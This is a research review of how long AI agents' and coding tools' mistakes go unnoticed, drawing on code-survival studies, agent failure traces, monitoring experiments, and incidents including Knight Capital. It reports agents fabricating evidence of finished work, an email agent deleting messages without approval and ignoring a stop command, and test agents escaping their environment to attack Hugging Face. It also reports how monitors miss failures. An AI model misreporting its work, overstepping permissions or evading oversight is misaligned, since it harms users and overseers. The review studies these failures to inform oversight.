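Most studies identify AI-written code by traces that coding tools leave, such as a bot account or a line naming the tool as co-author. These traces show that a tool was involved, but not who wrote each line. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) checked 325 merged pull requests (proposed sets of changes) that a public dataset attributed to agents. The agent had made substantive changes in 88.9% of them, and a person had made all the substantive changes in 6.2%. Code classed as human-written also includes some AI code, because people can paste it in without leaving a trace. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) instead uses a detector that examines the code itself, which can find unlabelled AI code but may also misclassify some code.

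Security tests of AI models give much higher failure rates than scans of real projects. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a test in which 45% of generated samples failed. Schreiber and Tippe (2025) scanned 7,703 AI-attributed files in public repositories and found at least one known type of weakness in 12.1% of them (*Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*). The two percentages measure different things, because a benchmark can concentrate on tasks where insecure answers are likely, while a repository contains code that somebody chose to keep. The scan also can't confirm that an attacker could exploit a weakness.

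Two other studies followed code after merging and compared AI-written and human-written changes in the same projects. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, looked for a later pull request that fixed the original one, using people and a language model to check each match. Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, tracked every line added to 182 projects over about a year and classified the reason for each later change. The table compares their results with those of Rahman and colleagues:

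| Measure | AI-written | Human-written | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged pull requests with a confirmed fix within 30 days | 3.7% | 2.3% | Takerngsaksiri and colleagues |
| Lines changed by a bug fix within 180 days | 4.0% | 2.7% | Xia and Miller |
| Lines changed for any reason by the end of 2025, counting each pull request equally | 28.0% | 34.5% | Rahman and colleagues |

The first two rows suggest that AI-written code has more bugs, but they count only bugs that someone found and fixed, so the difference could also come from people checking AI-written code more carefully. Xia and Miller also ran the same security scanner on both kinds of code, which doesn't depend on anyone noticing a bug. AI-written changes had about 1.5 times as many high-severity warnings per line. More careful checking therefore probably doesn't explain the whole difference, although some of the warnings may be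 false alarms.

The last row is harder to interpret because people change lines to add features as well as to fix bugs, and an unchanged line may still contain a bug that nobody has found.

In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026), the same three researchers later repeated their analysis in 88 ways, varying choices such as how to follow a line when someone moves it and whether to treat lines from one project as independent. For agents that developers supervise, mostly GitHub Copilot, almost every analysis pointed to later changes than in human code. For Devin, which works more autonomously, 15 of 22 comparisons across projects showed earlier changes than in human code when the researchers treated lines as independent. Only three did once they allowed for similarities within each project, no more than they would expect by chance.

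They also found that Xia and Miller's result on corrective changes depends on how the software classifies the reason for each change. Classifying by keyword is particularly unreliable. In their earlier work, one version of the rules used "auth" as a keyword for security work, which also matched "Co-authored-by", the label that agents add to their commits. That alone made agents' code appear to receive far more preventive changes. The evidence therefore suggests, but does not establish, that AI-written code receives more bug fixes, and the size of the difference is uncertain.

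Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that half of the fixes within 30 days came in the first week. The study counted no fixes after 30 days, so it doesn't show that people find most bugs within a week. For agents' pull requests, 70% of the fixes came from the same agent product that wrote the original code. Among people, bugs fixed by their own author seem to be shorter-lived. Pebblebed's *Who Writes the Bugs?* reports that such bugs in the Linux kernel lasted 0.88 years on average, about a third as long as those fixed by someone else. This may be partly because authors find the easy bugs first. An agent may not remember writing the original code, so it might not have the same advantage.

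*AI Code in the Wild* reports that when review before merging is shallow, AI-introduced defects persist longer and spread to more files and repositories. It also reports nearly identical insecure code in unrelated projects, probably because the developers used the same models. When a flaw is found in one project, developers of many others can therefore search their own code for it.

### Flaws that stay in the code

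*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) ran automatic checks on the code before and after each of 302,579 AI-attributed commits, then checked whether the problems each commit had introduced were still present in the latest version. It includes problems that nobody had fixed, which a study that starts from fixes would miss, but only those that an automatic check can recognise.

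| Time since the problem entered the code | Problems tracked | Still present |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 3 months | 242,793 | 21.3% |
| 3–6 months | 111,551 | 28.2% |
| 6–9 months | 89,135 | 19.4% |
| More than 9 months | 21,421 | 22.8% |

Of all the problems, 22.7% remained. Far more of the oldest ones were left than a steady rate of disappearance would produce, which suggests that many disappear early and the rest tend to stay, although the age groups may also differ in other ways. About 89% of the problems were minor matters of style and maintainability, such as unused variables, while 6% could make a program fail and 5% were security weaknesses. A problem could also disappear because someone rewrote that part of the program for another reason. Liu and colleagues followed only AI-attributed code, so their results don't show whether people's mistakes disappear sooner.

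#### A function that could not run

One case comes from Firecrawl, a popular tool for collecting web pages. Devin changed a function to pass on a value called `cache` but never defined that value. Any program that reached this line would stop with an error. A maintainer removed the argument 42 days later.

The error was obvious to anyone who used the function, so detection latency depended on how soon someone ran it and reported the failure. Liu and colleagues give only the total of 42 days, so it is unclear how much was detection latency and how much was response time. A study that looked only for fixes made within 30 days would have missed this one. The simple repair made the code work, but it could not complete tasks that had failed in the meantime. Anyone who had installed a faulty version would also have needed to update it.

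In another case, Copilot added code to Microsoft's Data Formulator that inserted a user-supplied table name directly into a database command, which might have let an attacker run their own commands. The vulnerability stayed in the code for several weeks before a maintainer removed it. Even after the fix, the operator of an affected system would need logs from those weeks to find out whether anyone had used the vulnerability to read or change data.

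### AI systems that find bugs

AI can also help find bugs sooner. Qu trained a model called VulnBERT to flag kernel commits that introduce bugs, which could warn developers before they merge a change. On commits from 2024, it caught 92.2% of those that introduced bugs and wrongly flagged 1.2% of the safe ones. It also rated the 2006 commit behind the 19-year memory leak as high-risk, although that commit may have been in its training data.

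Those results probably overstate how well VulnBERT would work in everyday use. Qu reports that 98.7% of the flagged commits were harmful, which implies that about half of the commits in the test were harmful. If only one in ten commits were harmful, about one alarm in ten would be false. Qu also collected the test labels in January 2026, so any 2024 bug that people had not found by then counted as safe code. The test therefore measures how well VulnBERT recognises bugs that people find within about two years, but not how well it recognises bugs that stay hidden for ten.

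More general models have found much older flaws. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found a 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old one in the video software FFmpeg. According to Anthropic, automated tests had run the faulty line in FFmpeg five million times without exposing the flaw.

Better tools for finding bugs don't necessarily shorten the measured lifetimes of vulnerabilities, at least at first. Fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to make it fail, came into wide use around 2016, but Alexopoulos and colleagues found no clear effect on the lifetimes of the Linux vulnerabilities that fuzzers are best at finding. One reason may be that fuzzers kept uncovering very old flaws. Another is that the study covered only vulnerabilities listed in a public catalogue, and developers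 often fix a newly introduced bug before it is listed.

AI systems could have the same effect. Each 20-year-old bug they uncover raises the average lifetime of the bugs fixed that year, even though finding it is an improvement. Kernel bugs fixed in 2025 had lasted 2.8 years on average, compared with 2.1 years in Qu's full dataset. A more informative measure would be how many bugs introduced in a given month are found within a fixed time, such as 90 days.

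Finding an old vulnerability also makes updating installed copies more urgent. Once a project publishes a fix, attackers can compare the old and new code to find the flaw, then exploit it against anyone still running the old version.

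## How long agents' mistakes stay hidden

Records of intrusions and old bugs give only indirect evidence of how long an agent's mistakes go unnoticed. Several studies from 2026 measure this more directly by recording what an agent does during a task and marking the step where it went wrong. A step is one turn in which the agent reasons and then acts, for example by running a command. Most of these studies report delays in steps instead of hours or days, so they show whether the agent, or a program watching it, could notice a mistake during the task. There is much less evidence about how long people take to notice a mistake after the agent has finished.

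### Where coding runs go wrong

In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,184 failed runs on 89 command-line tasks with automatic tests. The agents used seven models, mostly from 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A language model drafted labels for each failed run, and two people checked them and made the final decision. The labels marked the decisive error (the start of the mistake that made the run fail), the point after which the agent never got back on course, and the first visible sign of trouble.

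The median failed run lasted 27 steps. The median decisive error came at step 7, the median point of no recovery around step 12, and the median first sign near step 16. Subtracting 7 from 12 suggests that an agent typically had five steps in which to recover, but the median interval was only one step. Three invented runs show how both can be true:

| Run | Decisive error | Point of no recovery | Steps between them |
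|---|---|---|---|
| A | Step 1 | Step 12 | 11 |
| B | Step 7 | Step 8 | 1 |
| C | Step 20 | Step 21 | 1 |
| Median | Step 7 | Step 12 | 1 |

The two medians in the bottom row come from different runs, so the gap between them doesn't describe a typical run. The same problem affects Zhao and colleagues' estimate that the first visible sign appears after about ten steps. They compare medians, and the median for the first sign leaves out runs that never showed one, so the typical delay within a single run could be quite different.

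The number of steps left for recovery also varies widely around the median of one. In the real data, 39% of decisive errors left none, 44% left at least three, and about 20% left more than ten.

Zhao and colleagues call a run "unrecoverable" after the point of no recovery, meaning only that they saw no recovery. In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a Git repository. At step 2, its command to enter the repository failed without an error message, and the agent continued as if it had worked. By step 6 it had settled into the wrong folder, where it wrote every page. The first visible sign came at step 23, when Git reported that the folder was not a repository. The run counts as unrecoverable from step 6, yet a person could presumably have moved the finished pages to the right folder in a few minutes. The one-step interval therefore measures how soon agents stopped making useful corrections.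 The reversal window, W, may be much longer for a user who has a clean copy or can repair the result by hand.

These figures also cover only mistakes that caused a run to fail. In the same experiment, 71% of the successful runs contained at least one error that the agent corrected, typically within five steps. An agent's average mistake therefore probably doesn't last as long as those in the failed runs.

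### What a second model can catch

A user could have another model watch the agent and raise an alarm. Zhao and colleagues tested this with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which read only the beginning of a run, without knowing how it ended, and judged whether the run had already passed the point of no recovery. When it raised an alarm, it was right 82% of the time. But it missed most of the failures, especially when it knew only the name of the task:

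| Cause of the failure | Caught, given the task's name | Caught, given its main requirements too |
|---|---|---|
| A problem in the agent's environment | 38% | 42% |
| A false assumption | 15% | 32% |
| A gap in the agent's ability | 12% | 30% |
| An ignored requirement | 3% | 22% |
| All causes | 18.2% | 28.8% |

A monitor that hasn't been given a requirement can rarely detect that an agent has ignored it. If an agent rounds prices to two decimal places, its actions look normal unless the monitor has been told that the company needs four. Even when given the requirements, the monitor flagged fewer than 9% of failures before the point of no recovery. Its alarms mostly came when failures were already under way, which could still prevent wasted work but would rarely have let the agent correct itself in time.

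Most agents kept working after the point of no recovery. Only 18% of the failed runs ended soon afterwards. In another 24%, the agent spent a median of 21 more steps mainly trying to fix the wrong problem. The test environments were disposable, but in a live database each of those steps could add another change for someone to undo.

In 26% of the failed runs, the agent also claimed to have finished and fabricated evidence for it. In 84% of those cases, the fabrication began at or after the point of no recovery. These failures probably take longer to detect than ordinary mistakes, because a user who believes the false report has no reason to check the work. An independent test of the result would reveal the failure, as the automatic tests did in these runs.

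### Mistakes that surface at the end

*CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied six agents built on newer models, including GPT 5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi-K3. The agents operated desktop applications, mainly through screenshots, mouse clicks and typed commands. Their tasks combined several applications, and they needed information from one job to do the next. Typical mistakes were choosing records from the wrong year, ordering the wrong quantity after misreading it, and adding events to the wrong calendar.

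The researchers labelled 619 failures and measured the delay within each one, so their median doesn't have the subtraction problem. The median delay from the error to the first explicit evidence of it was 17 steps. The delay was at least three steps in 78% of cases, and in 17 cases (3%) no explicit evidence appeared before the run ended.

Of the errors that became explicit, 60% did so only at the final step. In one example, a user asked for his usual order from a restaurant chain. Kimi-K3 failed to open the order history at step 3 and carried on. The mistake became evident at step 43, when the agent falsely reported that the task was complete. If the evidence usually appears when an agent says it has finished, the delay depends largely on how much work was left when it made the mistake. Longer tasks would then have longer delays even if the mistakes were no harder to see. A person then has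 to read the final report and recognise that it is false, so 17 steps is only the first part of the detection latency.

#### Taking over after a mistake

Hu and colleagues then had each agent resume its own failed runs. They restored the computer to its state 0 to 25 steps after the error, gave the agent its earlier history and let it continue for up to 100 steps, without warning it that anything was wrong.

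The highest recognition rate for any agent was 44%, for Claude Opus 4.8 five steps after the error. Agents usually failed to repair the problems they recognised. On average across the six agents, 15.6% of the runs in which the agent recognised an error succeeded, compared with 12.2% of the others. Agents often mentioned the problem but left the wrong data in place or repaired only some of its consequences.

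The results changed when the screenshot of the original mistake dropped out of the agent's view. Agents could see only the latest 20 screenshots, so the mistake was at the edge of that history after 20 steps and outside it after 25:

| Agent | Recognised the error, after 20 steps | After 25 steps | Completed the task, after 20 steps | After 25 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 16.2% | 21.0% | 25.5% | 18.9% |
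| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18.8% | 27.3% | 7.7% | 0.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 18.5% | 15.0% | 23.1% | 9.1% |

The completion figures can be higher than the recognition figures because completion counts the best of three attempts, and because an agent can sometimes succeed without saying it noticed a mistake. Hu and colleagues suggest that an error becomes easier to notice as its effects grow, but harder to diagnose as the agent loses sight of its origin. If so, waiting would make detection more likely but also lengthen the response time, R. The evidence for this is thin. Kimi-K3's recognition rate fell, and Claude's decline from 7.7% to zero may reflect a single case, since one success in 13 would give 7.7%.

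Despite these low rates, GPT 5.5 completed 85% of the simpler tasks from which the researchers built the longer ones. The low rates may partly reflect the second-chance test, which included only tasks that an agent had already failed and so would tend to select the ones it found hardest. Kimi-K3 completed 67% of the simpler tasks but recognised at most 18.5% of its own errors, so skill at a task is a poor guide to whether an agent will notice its mistakes.

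A smaller model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, recognized an average of 19.9% of errors before training and 35.2% after training on 8,577 examples in which an agent made a mistake and then repaired it. Training on a similar amount of successful work raised the rate only to 23.6%. Even after training on the repair examples, the model missed almost two thirds of the errors.

### Wrong values without an error message

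An agent may also receive a wrong value from one of its tools, such as a database or booking service. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested how often agents notice this by inserting faults into 24 tasks in areas such as travel booking and share trading. In some trials the tool returned an explicit error, such as a timeout, and in others a plausible but wrong answer, with a number changed by 20–60% or an item missing from a list.

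| What the tool returned | Agent treated it as a problem |
|---|---|
| An explicit error | 91.3% |
| A plausible wrong value | 58.8% |
| A correct result | 26.8% |

The last row shows that agents sometimes reported a problem when nothing was wrong, so some of the apparent successes with wrong values may be false alarms that happened to coincide with a fault. The difference between the last two rows, 32 percentage points, better indicates how much the agents learned from the value itself.

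In the parts catalogue, rounding €0.0349 to €0.03 changed the price by 14%, less than any of the changes Kraishan made to numbers. A later agent reading that price would probably notice the error less than 58.8% of the time. It would also be working on a different task, since nobody would have asked it to check the catalogue.

An instruction to check every result made no measurable difference for the two models that received it. Models that reason before answering were compared with models from the same families that answer directly, and the share of faults they noticed was 9.3 percentage points lower. The reasoning models were more likely to change their next action after a fault, but reached the right final state about as often.

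Kraishan checked whether an agent reacted immediately after the faulty result, so the test doesn't show whether the agent would have noticed ten steps later. An agent that noticed the fault but wrote nothing about it also counted as having missed it. The six models were versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3, and stronger models may do better.

Agents that received a wrong value still reached the expected final state in 60.4% of trials, close to the 63.3% agreement between two fault-free runs. This comparison can overstate recovery because it covers only the data in the test environment. If an agent reads a wrong balance and reports it to a customer, the run counts as recovered because the account is unchanged, even though the customer still has the wrong figure.

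### Damage over 20 edits

Small losses can also accumulate when a user gives an agent one editing job after another without reading the results in between. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) introduces DELEGATE-52, a test that measures this using real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation.

The test pairs each edit with its opposite. For example, a model splits an organisation's accounts into separate files by type of expense, then in a new session merges those files into one list in date order. A perfect model would reproduce the original exactly, so the researchers can measure any loss without preparing a correct answer for every edit. They run ten round trips, or 20 interactions, starting each one from the previous result, including any damage.

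In VentureBeat's *Frontier AI models don't just delete document content, they rewrite it*, Laban says that the method tests more than whether an AI system can press "undo". Each edit takes place in a separate session, so the model cannot copy the original from earlier in the conversation and has to carry out the second instruction on whatever the first edit produced.

The best three of the 19 models did well at first but had lost about 25% of the content on average by the end:

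| Model | Score after 2 interactions | Score after 20 | Runs with a severe loss within 2 | Within 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% | 6.5% | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 73.1% | 13.7% | 49.7% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% | 13.9% | 55.2% |

Severe losses, meaning drops of at least ten points in one round trip, account for more than 80% of the total damage, so a typical document survived several round trips almost intact and then suffered a large loss in one. A user who carefully checked only the first two edits would have caught a severe loss in 17–28% of the runs that eventually had one. Early scores can also mislead someone choosing a model. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 both scored about 91% after two interactions, but ended at 48% and 64%.

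When losses are sudden, most of the damage probably entered at one or two points. A user who keeps every version could compare them to find those points and recover from there. Slow erosion would leave no such obvious place to return to.

The stronger models mostly changed content instead of deleting it. That makes the damage harder to notice, since a recipe with 800 grams of butter instead of 200 is just as long. Laban and colleagues wrote a separate comparison program for each field that could tell a harmless change of format from a change of meaning. General similarity measures, including asking GPT 5.4 to compare the documents, did poorly, explaining at most a quarter of the variation in those programs' scores.

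The damage depended greatly on the kind of work. With Python code, 17 of the 19 models preserved the content almost perfectly, but Gemini 3.1 Pro reached that standard in only 11 of the 52 fields. The models did more damage to longer documents. After 20 interactions, GPT 5.4 scored 91% on documents of about 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) and 60% on those of about 10,000. Giving GPT 5.4 basic tools for reading, writing and running code lowered its main score slightly, from 71.5% to 68.3%, although a better-designed agent might have benefited from them.

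The paper prompted debate about how far its results apply to everyday work. Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes it as a controlled evaluation of how well information survives, and part of an effort to understand why strong benchmark results don't always carry over to real tasks. People seldom ask for ten large reorganisations of a document and then reverse each one, and many would look at the document before the twentieth edit. Nobody looked at it during the test, so the test measures how much damage can accumulate before detection but doesn't measure how soon a user would detect it.

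The scores are also probably out of date. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o finished with 14.7%, while GPT 5.4, from March 2026, finished with 71.5%. If that trend has continued, the newest models lose less than a quarter of a document. The losses may still be sudden, because even the better models in the test had severe losses, though fewer and later.

### Two months with one agent system

Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, measured detection delays in hours and days. Wu runs a personal assistant that uses AI models to collect information, maintain notes and send summaries through messaging apps. It has about 40 scheduled jobs and has been in continuous use since early March 2026. Between 9 April and 2 June, Wu documented 22 failures during which every automatic indicator showed normal operation.

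The failures lasted from 13 hours to 60 days. In the shortest, the agent finished a task and wrote a note about it in a file reserved for control instructions. The note switched the assistant into a mode in which it answered every message with a short code, which another component removed before delivery. The user therefore received no replies, although each component was working as designed.

The longest case involved a backup to an external disk. The operating system was blocking the backup job's access to the disk, and it blocked some of the diagnostic tools too. Those tools returned nothing, which the system recorded as normal. Wu counts this as 60 days of silence, but that included several weeks spent testing and rejecting six explanations, so part of it seems to have been response time (R) rather than detection latency (L). A broken backup also shortens W for every other mistake, because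 the newest copy on that disk gets older each day.

In other incidents, a model turned an error into believable text. One nightly job used a model to find connections among the user's notes. A malformed character caused the request to fail, and the error messages ended up where the research material should have been. The model wrote a confident analysis of a crisis at a well-known AI platform, which the assistant sent to the user as a routine summary. An empty message might have prompted the user to investigate, but this one looked like the job's normal output.

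#### Who noticed

A person reading the assistant's output discovered about 70% of the failures. Typical clues were a summary that seemed shallow or a report that never arrived. The system had 4,286 software tests and 827 automatic checks, but the tests caught almost none of these failures. This is partly because Wu selected only silent failures, and one that a test caught immediately would not have qualified.

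Wu estimates that detecting a silent failure took ten to a hundred times as long as repairing it, although the backup problem was presumably an exception. The operator responded by setting aside 30 minutes a week to read the output as an ordinary user would.

Wu also reviewed 15 of the incidents to see whether automatic checks could have prevented them. The checks already in place would have fully prevented none of the incidents and given partial warning of two. In 12 cases, no check had been designed to cover the cause. The operator added new checks after each incident, and Wu judged that in 13 of the 15 cases these would block at least half of similar failures.

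For months, 67 of the checks ran no code and reported success every time, because their instructions were in a field that the program didn't read. Wu discovered this by deliberately introducing a fault that a new check should have caught and seeing no alarm.

#### What the incidents leave out

The study describes one system over eight weeks, so its frequencies may not apply to other systems. Wu designed and owns the system, and Claude helped to build it, investigate the incidents and write the paper. Nobody else independently classified the failures. The person reading the output also knew what it should look like, so an employee who receives an automatic report from another department might notice far fewer mistakes.

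As with Mandiant's intrusions, the data leaves out failures that nobody had discovered. The system had also been running for only about 90 days when the study period ended, so the data could not include delays longer than that.

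## When agents act faster than people can notice

A person could read much of what Wu's assistant produced, since it had only about 40 scheduled jobs. A company that runs many agents at once cannot rely on that, and each hour of delay costs it more. If *n* agents each take *r* actions a minute and someone notices a problem after *L* minutes, the number of actions they take before anyone notices is

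n × r × L.

Suppose a retailer has 50 agents updating its product database, each making two changes a minute. Someone gives them a faulty instruction at 9 a.m. and a colleague notices it at 5 p.m. By then the agents have made 50 × 2 × 480 = 48,000 changes. An employee who makes 20 changes an hour would have made 160 in the same time. To keep the agents to 160, someone would have to notice the faulty instruction within 96 seconds.

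Many of the 48,000 changes may be fine, but someone has to check which ones are. At 30 seconds each, checking them all would take one person 400 hours, or ten working weeks. The response time, R, therefore grows with L unless software can do the checking.

Faster agents also shorten any recovery window measured in versions, such as Google Drive's limit of 100 newer versions. An agent that saves once a minute reaches that limit in 100 minutes, and five such agents sharing a file reach it in 20.

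Agents can keep acting after someone notices a mistake, so the full count also includes whatever they do until someone stops them. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, described how this happened when she used OpenClaw on her email. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and instruct through messaging apps. She had told it to suggest deletions and wait for her approval, but it began deleting messages anyway. She noticed and told it to stop from her phone, but it carried on until she ran to the computer and stopped it. She thought it had lost the instruction to wait for approval while condensing its conversation history to make room for a large inbox. Because L was close to zero, the damage depended on how quickly she could reach the computer.

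### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 its software bought and sold shares by mistake for about 45 minutes, and the company lost more than $460 million. The US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated and reported in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) that the trouble began with an update to eight servers.

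The servers split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Their software still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg was supposed to stop once it had traded the number of shares the customer wanted. In 2005 Knight moved the code that counted those shares, so Power Peg would no longer stop when an order was filled. Knight didn't retest the function after the move.

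The 2012 update was meant to replace Power Peg with a new feature, and it reused the old function's on-off setting. Knight began installing the update in stages on 27 July. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. On that server, an order for the new feature would switch on Power Peg.

The mistake did no harm for up to five days, during which copying the new code to one server would have fixed it. Starting at about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails about a "Power Peg disabled" error before the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

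When the market opened, the eighth server began sending orders regardless of how many shares it had already traded. It turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, an average of about 1,500 a second. Senior staff saw a large position building at the open, so they probably knew within minutes that something was wrong. But the position appeared in an account that held trades from several sources, and they couldn't quickly tell which source it came from. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technicians looked for the cause while the software kept trading.

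In one attempted repair, they rolled back the new code on the seven servers where it was working correctly, leaving the old code in place. The old code had been harmless only while nothing switched Power Peg on, but customers' orders still carried the reused setting, which did. These servers began running Power Peg too, and the number of unwanted orders grew.

Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty, which was small compared with the trading loss.

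### Why most of the trades stood

The other party to each trade might already have resold the shares or used the price to make another decision. Exchanges could cancel a trade as "clearly erroneous" if its price was far enough from the market price. In 2012, a trader normally had to request a cancellation within 30 minutes of the trade. For trades that Knight made at 9:31, the deadline was 10:01, about 15 minutes before its software stopped.

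The deadline wasn't the main obstacle, because exchanges could also review trades on their own initiative, and the New York Stock Exchange did. The price test ruled out most of Knight's trades. During normal trading hours, the required difference depended on how many stocks an event affected:

| Stocks affected | Price difference needed to cancel a trade |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 | 3–10%, depending on the share price |
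| 5 to 19 | 10% |
| 20 or more | 30% |

Knight had traded 154 stocks, so the 30% test applied, and the exchange cancelled trades in only six of them. The SEC found 37 stocks whose price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading. Some trades in those stocks might have qualified for cancellation if the error had affected fewer than 20 stocks.

Exchanges had adopted these thresholds for cancelling trades after the "flash crash" of May 2010, when traders complained that they couldn't predict which trades would stand. Cancelling Knight's trades would have moved part of its loss to people who had done nothing wrong. Cancelling thousands of orders that an agent had placed with suppliers could likewise move losses to the suppliers. One supplier might cancel an order as a favour, but hundreds that have already bought materials probably won't.

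### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The tests measured how well the agents could exploit software flaws, and OpenAI had not authorised the agents to attack anyone outside. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), except the date of the June alert, which comes from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

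| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an unauthorised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the agents' activity, but they decide not to stop the evaluation |
| 4 July | Heavy agent activity causes an outage in an internal service |
| 8 July | OpenAI has rebuilt the service, and agents set up a new message board |
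| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion by an unknown attacker |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual account activity starts an investigation at OpenAI |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion |

Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research examined the agents' records at OpenAI's invitation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that more than 50 agents joined the new board within a few hours and exchanged over a thousand messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had taken part in the attack. A person spending ten seconds on each message or file would need almost five working weeks to read them all. Fortune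 (2026) reports that the attack involved about 17,600 actions, most of which failed.

OpenAI took nine days after the break-in on 11 July to recognise that its own agents were responsible. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, blames monitoring that failed to alert the researchers running the tests. But the agents' speed doesn't explain the whole delay, because people at OpenAI had seen signs of the behaviour in May and June. The leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the agents' message board or understand its importance. Their rebuild wiped the board only as a side effect, and agents had a new one by 8 July.

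Stopping the agents also took time. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company blocked the evaluation on 20 July. By 23 July, it had reports that it had shut down all work involving that family of models. It then found one more version still running and shut it down on 29 July.

Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced stolen credentials. These repairs could restore the company's control of its systems, but Axios reports that the agents had also downloaded four private code repositories, and the repairs couldn't retrieve those copies.

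### How much people can review

Many companies already have agents producing more code than their staff can read. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers a software company that told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The study tracks 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
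|---|---|---|
| Pull requests, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 3.1 |
| People reviewing them, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The share of pull requests without human review rose from 11% to 32% while the total roughly tripled, so the number of unreviewed pull requests grew about ninefold. People commented on more pull requests than before, but not nearly enough to keep up with the growth.

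The obvious measures of quality hardly changed. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but don't rule out a gradual one.

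A team reverts a change only after somebody notices a problem, so a steady revert rate could mean that the code is as good as before or that people are finding a smaller share of its errors. Two weeks is a short time to look for bugs, since half of the Linux kernel bugs in Qu's analysis lasted more than eight months. If the revert rate stays the same while the number of changes triples, the number of reverts triples too. The company was also unusually favourable to AI, with no limits on spending and many new projects, so other companies may see different results.

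Studies of public projects disagree about how often people skip review, partly because they count differently. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that, in its sample, most pull requests people made with AI help closed without explicit review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) calculated a rate for each project and found that the median project merged almost no changes without review, whether a person or an agent wrote them. Both findings can be true if a few very active projects merge a large share of all unreviewed changes. Among projects that skipped reviews, 69% of agents' changes to tests were merged without review, compared with 25% of their bug fixes, so developers seem to save their attention for riskier code.

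Review is least common where one person runs many agents. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI, but fewer than 30% of those from people operating fleets of agents. Among projects that stayed active throughout, the figure for fleet operators was 40%. Their earlier habits explain part of the gap, since only about half of their pull requests had received a review in early 2024, before they had agents.

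Faster merging is weaker evidence of careless review. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests merged faster than people's on average, but four of the five agents' pull requests also drew more comments. The agents' work may have merged faster because their tasks were smaller or better defined.

### Monitors that work at the same speed

Software can read 100 changes a minute, which is too fast for the retailer's staff. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an AI-assisted monitor first flagged the July intrusion. The company then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 logged events, which took hours instead of the usual days. Its response still depended on people, and the intruding agents had spread through its systems over a weekend. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches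 somebody within minutes on any day of the week.

OpenAI later ran its automatic reviewer on some of the agents' records and found that it would have flagged many of their dangerous actions. But these runs were already known to be harmful, so the test doesn't show how often the reviewer would interrupt harmless work. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of the retailer's 48,000 changes, staff get 480 false alarms a day, or one every minute they are at work. AI analysis also makes mistakes. Wijk and colleagues delegated much of the work of examining about 1,300 very long transcripts to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

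A very fast error can be easier for software to catch than a slow one. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where its unwanted positions appeared, but nothing enforced it. Those positions reached $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, an average of about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic cutoff at that limit could have stopped the trading almost at once. Comparing the orders that entered the router with those that left it would also have exposed the fault. Knight relied instead on a person watching a monitoring program that fell behind when trading was heavy.

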